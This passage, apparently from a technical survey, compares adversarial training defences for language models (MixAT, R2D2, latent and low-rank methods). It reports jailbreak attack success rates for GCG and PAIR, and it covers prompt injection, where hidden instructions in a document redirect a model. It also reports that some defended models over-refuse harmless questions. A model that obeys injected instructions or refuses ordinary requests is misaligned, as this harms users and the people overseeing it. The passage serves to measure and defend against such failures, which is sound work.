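| Latent, utility by fine-tuning | 45.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| Latent, utility by penalty | 95.0% | 93.2% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
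| Rephrased text only | 97.5% | 94.0% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 92.5% | 56.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

When a model was trained on continuous perturbations alone, at least one attack succeeded on more than half the harmful requests. Training on rephrased text alone did no better overall, but MixAT, which combines the two, reduced the figure to 15%. Adding GCG examples halved that figure, but took eight times the compute and made the model refuse more harmless questions. MixAT also makes some models refuse too often. Its Llama 3 version answered only 40% of the XSTest questions, compared with 98% for the original model.

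The two latent rows come from Dékány and colleagues' own training runs and may understate the method's performance. The more robust of the two models scored 22.9% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues' released model failed on 40% of requests, while the retrained version failed on 67.5%. The 40% figure also contradicts the claim in the *MixAT* abstract that earlier defences all fail on more than half.

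Success rates for individual attacks are not very reliable either. In Xhonneux and colleagues' test, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues found the reverse order, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT.

Newer methods mostly change what the model trains on or how the losses combine. The WARDEN method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to difficult adversarial examples and leaves the continuous attack unchanged. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed unwanted answer to cover more kinds of harmful behaviour, and reports better robustness without loss of usefulness. It also tests for excessive refusals, which the early work on R2D2 overlooked.

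### Choosing the layer and the budget

Casper and colleagues concede that their results depend on which layer is perturbed and that the size of a perturbation to hidden activations is hard to interpret. They chose fairly early layers by trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four evenly spaced layers and searched for a suitable perturbation budget in every experiment. The budget is easier to interpret for embeddings, since it can be set as a fraction of their average size. Xhonneux and colleagues used between 5% and 10%. Larger budgets made their models more robust but less useful, and some combinations of settings produced a robust but useless model.

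The best layer and budget also vary by model. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026), He, Lin and colleagues got the best results from full latent training at layer 4 with a budget of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, and at layer 8 with a budget of 1.5 on Qwen-2.5-3B. Finding such settings takes many training runs, which are not counted in the usual figures for compute per step.

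### The low-rank method of July 2026

He et al. reduce the computation needed for latent training itself. With eight PGD steps, the attack takes about two thirds of that computation. They work with language models turned into classifiers, for example to judge whether a film review is positive, and make two changes.

The first change is to freeze the model's weights and train only a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

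$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ selects 64 of the thousands of directions in the activations. The correction replaces the activations' values along those directions with $Wh + b$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Its trainable parameters number at most 0.02% of the model's weights. Later layers also use earlier tokens, so correcting only the last token isn't enough. On the smallest model, extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

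The second change is to run the attack on a copy of the model without a quarter of the units in its feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights. The program removes the units with the smallest product of activation and gradient. The resulting perturbations still work on the full model, and training on them raised GCG's success rate only from 26% to 33%. Removing random units instead raised it to 95%, and removing the half of the units with the smallest products raised it to 89%.

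These are the results on film reviews. Compute is in trillions of operations per step, and "random" is an attack that tries random tokens.

| Model | Compute, full | Compute, low-rank | GCG success, full | GCG success, low-rank | Random, full | Random, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 2% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 10% | 26% | 6% | 38% |
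| Pythia-1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 14% | 33% | 1% | 14% |

The low-rank method used 29.6% fewer operations per step on average, but the saving varied from 16% on Llama to 41% on Qwen. By He and colleagues' formula, an attack on an unpruned copy of Llama would give the same 16% saving, so pruning seems to have contributed nothing there. On Qwen, part of the saving comes from perturbing layer 18 instead of layer 8, which shortens the backward pass.

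Measured time per step fell by 31.8% on Pythia but only 12.7% on Qwen. Peak memory fell much more, by 56.6% on Pythia and 73.8% on Qwen, where it dropped from 56 GB to 15 GB. This makes training possible on much smaller GPUs. The loss of robustness may be acceptable for someone limited by memory, but it is harder to justify for someone limited by time, since GCG succeeded about 2.4 to 7.5 times as often as with full latent training. The GCG test was fairly weak, with ten rounds on 100 examples, and He and colleagues did not test chat models or jailbreaks.

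### From latent perturbations to real prompts

An attacker who types text can't produce an arbitrary embedding or activation. As with images, robustness to latent perturbations therefore protects against real inputs only if latent attacks and input attacks exploit similar weaknesses. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma. The result is encouraging but limited evidence for language models in general.

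In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) explain theoretically why embedding perturbations help against jailbreak prompts. They base the explanation on models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and use it to propose an extra penalty that improves the training.

In two experiments, the protection failed to carry over. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long and the attacker adds 10 more. GCG succeeded on 92% of these inputs without a defence, 88% after full latent training, 52% with the low-rank method and 4% after R2D2, which trains on real adversarial text. The added tokens may have changed the activations by more than the latent budget allowed.

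The other experiment concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is processing. *SecPO* (2026) tested six ways of adding embedding attacks to the training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Injections then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of adversarial texts without running attacks during training. The fixed texts took less computation and worked at least as well, so the rest of the *SecPO* experiments use text attacks.
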